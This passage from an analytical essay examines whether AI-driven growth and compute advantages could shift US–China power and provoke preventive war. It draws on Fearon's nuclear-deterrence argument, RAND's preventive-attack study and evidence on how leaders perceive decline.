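Over time, though, machines take on more tasks and also help to invent better machines. Jones and Tonetti find that American growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy starts to behave as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A state growing at close to 10% a year while its rival stayed at 3% would make up the gap from 80 to 100 in less than four years.

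These forecasts rest on an estimate of past automation that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic, because they got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, much of their historical result would weaken. But the weak-link argument is sound, and it fits the slow adoption of AI in hospitals and offices.

Weak links limit the growth a country gets from AI more than they limit the harm AI can do to it. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link is essential, breaking one can do great damage. An AI system that was brilliant at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to growth, but someone could use it to hack a financial system. A country could therefore use AI to damage a rival's economy long before AI transformed its own.

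Official statistics may also miss some growth. Epoch AI calculates that they have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. It says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. In the table above, 2 points of growth separate a leader that loses its place in 12 years from one that never loses it.

### Why growth may not bring conquest

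Even if AI made one country many times richer than its rival, that country would still have to turn its wealth into victory. Aschenbrenner expects that it could. He imagines robot factories making millions of missile interceptors, and new weapons and defences that repeatedly upset nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, whose bargaining model of war appeared earlier, disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

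Fearon starts with how nuclear weapons changed war. Before 1945 a country had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear-armed state can destroy the cities without winning a battle, and no reliable defence exists. North Korea has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and a minuscule economy. In an earlier age any determined great power could have overrun it unless another came to its aid. Now it is quite safe from invasion, and America, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to coerce it into giving up its own.

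Population and output used to matter for survival because they determined how many soldiers and tanks a state could field. Fearon argues that this link no longer holds for a state with a modest nuclear force that could survive an attack and strike back. Its rival could grow its economy enormously and still be unable to conquer it.

AI could undo this in two ways. One is by making possible a strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads, and destroy them at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If there were a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The defender can make the strike even harder with cheap decoys. Edward Geist, an analyst whose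 work Fearon cites, thinks that combining readings from the many sensors involved may be beyond any computer.

A cyberattack on the opponent's command system would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy them or overthrow the government. To guard against such attacks, states can also disconnect more of their command systems from outside networks and use codes on paper.

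The other way is a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles, which Fearon considers even less likely. Missiles can change course at random, and even a very intelligent defender can't predict random changes. If missile defence did become excellent, a state could deliver its weapons by other routes, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon allows that AI able to control the minds of generals would undo these arguments, though there might then be more serious problems than nuclear strategy.

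Fearon thinks AI could still help a state take territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It could also help a state take marginal territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities for. If China got much better targeting before the United States did, it could use this against American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that on the whole AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

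### Submarines and faster science

The best test of Fearon's argument is the nuclear submarine, whose value depends on staying hidden. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners could have expected by the end of the class's life.

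Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, offer a plausible route to such an advance. They make extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they have to be kept very cold. Versions that worked at higher temperatures would be much easier to use at sea in large numbers. In early 2026, AI was starting to help researchers look for them, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

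Suppose ten submarines are on patrol and new sensors give the attacker a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 40% of the time, and one is enough to destroy many cities, which supports Fearon. But the chances may not be independent, since a sensor that exposes one submarine will probably expose others of the same design. Faster science is most threatening in this case, because a single discovery could defeat a whole class of weapon that took decades to build.

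The threatened state would have other forces and could respond. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships and submarines cannot follow. Britain is worse placed because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The danger depends on whether better sensors arrive before the threatened state can move its submarines to lakes or deploy decoys and mobile launchers. The attacker would also need time to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

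Faster sensing could therefore weaken a nuclear force for some years, and efforts to restore it could be expensive and dangerous. Even so, a sane leader would be far from confident in ordering a disarming strike. Rendall and colleagues reply that such confidence may not be needed, because fear of a disarming strike could push a government to fire early in a crisis, even if such a strike were impossible. They also object that being hard to imagine does not make a capability improbable.

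Nuclear powers can also compete by taking risks. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher chance of nuclear war, and the winner may be the side that cares more about what is at stake. The United States could therefore lose a crisis over Taiwan if China cared more about the island, even if American output were ten times China's.

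### What is left of the three measures

If AI workers can replace people, population alone becomes a poor measure of potential power. An analyst also has to count compute and assume how much work AI can do, and that assumption can reverse the ranking of two countries. Adding compute also makes potential power less useful as an early warning of decline, because a country's compute in 2030 will depend on chips that don't exist yet, whereas analysts can already estimate how many soldiers it could have in 2040 from the children now at school.

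Economic power remains the best guide to what a state can build. But if growth rates diverge, last year's GDP quickly goes out of date, and leaders would do better to consider the difference in growth rates and whether a rival can copy its cause.

Fearon's objection does the most damage to Copeland's scheme because it undercuts the last step, from military power to the ability to conquer a rival great power. Counts of ships and missiles would still help in judging who could take or hold Taiwan, but would help little in judging whether either great power could conquer the other. China could then pass the United States in output, compute and conventional forces, and push it out of much of Asia, while American cities and the American government remained as safe from invasion as North Korea's are now. The loss would be serious, but it would not threaten the survival of the United States, and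 in Copeland's theory a declining state's reason to start a major war is the threat to its survival.

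## When the loss of an AI lead would look inevitable to leaders

Leaders cannot observe relative power directly. They have to judge from trade figures, lists of warships, ambassadors' letters and now rankings of AI models whether their state is losing ground and whether they can do anything about it. In Copeland's theory, leaders act on these judgments, so their mistakes matter as much as the facts.

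### British and German judgements before 1914

Around 1900 Britain was losing ground in industry, finance, and naval and military power at the same time. Friedberg explains in *The Weary Titan* why Britain's rulers were slow to understand the early evidence or respond to it. They relied heavily on simple indicators that gave a distorted picture.

The navy's two-power standard is a good example. From 1889 Britain aimed to match the next two largest navies combined, and it remained supreme in number of battleships for years. But in the early 1900s it was comparing itself mainly with France and Russia, while the United States and Japan were building large fleets. The count also didn't include where the ships were, so it didn't show that Britain could no longer control distant seas by itself.

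Trade figures were little better, because both sides of the tariff debate could find accurate ones to support them. Joseph Chamberlain, who wanted tariffs to protect British industry, pointed to weak exports of manufactured goods, while his free-trade opponents pointed to the growth in total trade.

Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, describes the opposite mistake. Russia looked weak after Japan defeated it in 1905, but by 1914 statesmen across Europe overestimated it and expected it to become overwhelmingly strong. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that the future belonged to Russia, according to his secretary's diary. This belief frightened Germany and encouraged France, Russia's ally, to stand firm.

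An official in Washington who watched only one AI indicator could make either mistake.

| Indicator | Recent figures | How the American lead looks |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese or open-weight models | 7 months on average in 2023–25, 4 months in 2026 | Slipping |
| Share of AI compute | 72% against China's 10% | Secure |
| Expected chip output to 2028 | Nvidia's grows about fourfold, Huawei's much less | Growing |
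| Electricity added in 2025 | 120 billion kWh against China's 490 billion | Slipping |
| AI researchers moving to the United States | Down 89% since 2017 | Slipping |

The lag in months between rival countries' AI models is probably the closest equivalent to a battleship count. It is easy to understand and newspapers report it often, but it leaves out the chips, electricity and people that will produce the next models.

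### Four premises and their objections

Before leaders concluded that nothing short of war could save an AI lead, they would have to accept four premises:

1. The loss is in the power base, and not only in current models or this year's chips.
2. The state's own efforts cannot reverse it.
3. Cutting the rival off from chips, equipment or knowledge cannot stop it.
4. The loss will last.

A state's AI base is what it will use to build future AI: electricity, researchers, the capacity to make chips, and the skills that let ordinary firms use the technology. The objection to calling a loss in this base inevitable is that a country can replace most of its chips, or lose and regain researchers, within a few years. Russia's population advantage over Germany could not change that quickly. Part of the American base also lies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so an official who looks only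 at assets on American soil will misjudge it.

Most American weaknesses in AI are ones the government can fix, for example by cutting visa fees and speeding up permits for power lines. But leaders consider what they can get past a legislature, the courts and local residents as well as what is physically possible. Chamberlain thought tariffs would save British industry, but voters rejected them in 1906. A president who expected domestic opponents to block every remedy might see a reversible decline as inevitable. Copeland's theory doesn't explain this kind of pessimism well because it leaves out domestic politics.

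The main objection to the third premise today is that American export controls still hold back Chinese chipmaking. Those controls would lose most of their force if China learned to make the equipment and memory itself, and sabotage might then take their place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If that worked, a trailing state would have a remedy other than war. But the victim might retaliate, so sabotage could easily lead to war anyway.

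Leaders may also doubt that the loss will last. Patell and Guest note that America's adversaries might expect to catch up in AI eventually, or to gain strategic advantages elsewhere. A government that expects this only has to get through the dangerous years. But a rival might use those years to make its lead permanent, for example by disarming everyone else.

All four premises have to be true for the decline to be inevitable. If leaders gave each a 70% chance and treated them as independent, they would put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. In the earlier bargaining example, the stake was worth 10 and the declining state's chance of winning would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. With a 24% risk of that fall, war is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.3.

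But the premises are not independent. A country that has lost its chip industry, for instance, will probably also find it hard to recover by its own efforts. If all four premises were true together or false together, the chance that they all hold would be 70%, and war would be the better choice if its losses were below about 4.6, close to the threshold of 5 for a certain fall. The threshold levels off as the risk rises because the state can always give up the stake without a fight. An official who bases all four premises on one broad belief, such as that China builds things and America no longer can, will therefore see much more reason to fight than one who doubts each premise separately.

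### Three ways to lose an AI lead

Suppose Chinese companies keep matching each American model within four to eight months. If the lag stays the same, the United States isn't declining by that measure. It still loses some economic power, because its companies have less time to sell the best product without competition, and some military power, because each new hacking tool gives it an advantage for only a few months. A shorter lag would increase both losses.

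The fall is limited, however, because a company that only imitates can catch up but can't pull ahead. American companies can also make imitation harder, for example by guarding their weights more closely or keeping their best models for internal use. The loss might well last, but it is not in the underlying base of power and the state has remedies, so it is a poor example of inevitable decline.

If China made advanced chips at scale and had more electricity to run them, it would be much closer to what Germany feared in Russia. The United States would again be the declining state. It would lose ground first in potential power, as China built factories and power stations, then in economic power, as Chinese data centres did more of the world's work, and finally in military power, once Chinese forces used the extra compute. Export controls could no longer stop this, and factories and grids last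 a long time. The United States could still build its own, so its leaders would have to judge whether they could do it fast enough.

The US is some way from the point where losing its AI lead to China would look inevitable. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. Even in the optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei's output would also only double each year to 2030, so Huawei would stay about as far behind in relative terms unless Nvidia slowed down. If Huawei's output tripled every year while Nvidia's doubled, Huawei would catch up in about eight years.

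A decline that slow gives the United States little reason to fight in Powell's model. A state whose chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.4 over eight years would lose 2.5 percentage points a year. In the earlier example, even a costless war isn't worthwhile unless the chance drops by more than about 4.4 points in a single year. Powell would therefore expect the two sides to reach a bargain in the case that best fits Copeland's idea of an inevitable decline.

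The declining state could instead be China. If American AI greatly speeds up American research, China could fall behind even as its own models, factories and armed forces improve. It would lose potential power first, because it would be less able to invent than the United States. Military power could follow quickly if the inventions included weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times as fast within five years.

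Suppose each country makes one unit of progress a year, and the United States is half a unit ahead. If AI doubles the American pace and China's stays the same, the gap is 3.5 units after three years. But if Chinese companies get equally good research tools six months after the Americans, the gap stops growing at one unit. At the new pace, that is still a six-month lag. Beijing's view of whether its decline is inevitable would then depend largely on whether it can buy, steal or reinvent the tools and has the compute to use them.

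| Case | Declining state | Power it loses | Most doubtful premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival keeps matching models within months | United States, if the lag shrinks | Some economic and military power | The loss is in the base |
| A rival makes its own chips at scale and has more electricity | United States | Potential, then economic, then military | The state's own efforts cannot reverse it |
| The leader's AI speeds up its own research | The trailing state, at present China | Potential, and perhaps military soon afterwards | The loss will last |

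A trailing China would not be the militarily dominant state that Copeland's first assertion describes. But if China and the United States are the only great powers, rough military equality would be enough. Beijing would then have a reason to act before AI transformed American forces, if it expected that transformation.

### What American and Chinese leaders said and did

American leaders have mostly described their lead as real and worth defending. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way.

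In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind the United States. The White House explained that he was referring to AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Trump still sounded confident in September 2026, when he said that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

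The government also acted as though it could protect its position. It promised to remove regulations that slowed American companies, and in November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science. The order compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. By July 2026 the administration was threatening action over the copying of American models. These policies rest on the assumption that American effort and limits on China can still make a difference. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the same assumption that August when he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

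The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China is harder to interpret. A government that thought it was losing its lead for good would be very unlikely to sell its rival chips better than any Huawei makes. But officials had also argued that sales would preserve the lead. When the administration allowed sales of a weaker chip in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On either interpretation, officials seem to have thought they had options.

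Chinese leaders have admitted they are behind. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that China must face up to its gaps in AI and become self-reliant. That October the party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies over the next five years.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This reduced China's compute in the short run and created customers for Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected to lose everything within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

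Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A president who wants investors to pay for data centres has reason to sound confident, and a party leader who wants officials to work harder has reason to emphasise the gaps. Bethmann Hollweg, by contrast, expressed his despair about Russia in private. The American and Chinese governments' actions are better evidence, and neither government acted as though its decline were inevitable. Washington acted as if it could keep its lead, and Beijing as if it could catch up by building its own industry.

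### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash ask what would follow politically if AGI radically changes the balance of power, as technology forecasters predict, but they do not try to settle whether it will. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the study's framework has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

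The expected power shift covers most of what Copeland and Powell discuss, including how large, fast and lasting the change would be. The last variable, in RAND's version, is the fear that a stronger rival will attack or make excessive demands. This differs from Copeland's inevitable decline because a state might be sure that it will fall behind a neighbour and equally sure that the neighbour will leave it alone, as Britain came to feel about the United States.

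The study also covers whether an attack would work, which the four premises about decline leave out. An AI industry spread over many sites is hard to destroy. On the earlier estimates, Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 4% of American compute. If America's total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips would make up for losing Colossus 2 in a little over two weeks. Destroying half of the country's compute would set it back by about nine months. Both recovery times assume that the chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere survive. An attack could also do more harm than these estimates suggest if it hit the one site training a crucial model.

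Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how preventive pressure might turn into war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival's. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive "attacks". That wording suits the problem better, because a state might sabotage a rival's laboratory without starting a war.

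The stronger side is the more likely attacker partly because a state that already has AGI knows that it works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over a forecast. AGI might also give its owner better weapons and so make an attack easier. The finding fits Copeland's first assertion well, since a monopolist who expects a rival to catch up is dominant but declining. In the example of the leader whose AI speeds up research, China has more to fear at first. The danger of an American attack comes later, if the United States has pulled far ahead and sees China about to follow.

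The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark quotes RAND's conclusion that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Those odds rise further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

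There is a little evidence from role-playing exercises that such beliefs affect the policies people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these exercises about the American government's response to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People in an exercise don't have to live with the results, so they may be bolder than real officials. Still, a government that bypasses its usual procedures excludes some of the people who might have talked it out of a mistake.

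Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the other end of the debate from RAND, among those who think preventive conflict quite likely. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have sabotage in mind, while RAND's low figure is for war, so both could be right if states sabotaged each other's AI projects without escalating to war.

One way to reduce the risk is to make an attack less useful. RAND's study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single strike could stop a country's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a strategy on this idea, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's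 AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. These preparations would weaken the case for war on both sides, because a rival would gain less by attacking the United States and American leaders would have less to fear from coming second.

### Uncertainty, belief and disbelief

Leaders in 2026 don't know how powerful AI will become or how close their rivals are. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. Governments that can't tell what a rival has will assume the worst, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962, through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a long, secretive one, provided governments could track each other's progress through published tests and compute use. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would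 react in a crisis.

Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Openness is also hard to arrange because, as Kreps concedes, a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off.

Clear evidence would reassure a government that had exaggerated its rival's progress, but it would confirm the fears of one that had judged correctly. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose war would bring a loss of 3. A state that sees a 20% chance of a deep decline will not attack. If reliable evidence settled the matter, there would be a 20% chance that it confirmed the decline and the state attacked. A state that sees a 50% chance would attack without the evidence, so the evidence would prevent war half the time. More information therefore helps when leaders are already alarmed,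 but it can do harm when they are relaxed.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another of its papers, also allows for both effects. Uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't judge the size and timing of the danger.

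Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks stability depends less on the real pace of AI progress than on what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't overturn nuclear deterrence, a government could still attack if it thought its rival was about to use AI to do so. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because the peace on offer looked worse. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same way.

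Chinese leaders might also not feel this way. Mueller suggests that they could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what they could through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would ruin that plan. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. If they do consider an attack, one that risks a great-power war should be the easiest kind to deter, because such a war would be so destructive. Mueller worries more about small attacks that seem low-risk or deniable and then escalate.

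Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI can do. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues also quote, does the opposite. It may sound encouraging in Washington, but to Beijing it amounts to a warning that second place is worthless. Even a more careful president would find it hard to lower expectations, because AI companies are much more vocal on the subject and raise money by promising great things.

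Leaders who dismiss AI's promises as science fiction may be less likely to start a war. Rendall and colleagues don't regard this as good news, because the same disbelief would lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI could transform the world may make them take its dangers more seriously, but it may also make them more willing to attack a rival that is about to get it.

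But disbelief is a fragile protection against war. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself at explosive speed. A government that had dismissed this possibility until the evidence was plain would discover its whole decline at once. It would have very little time for the measures it might have taken over the years if it had been less dismissive, such as dispersing its data centres, building up its own chip supply and negotiating some limits.
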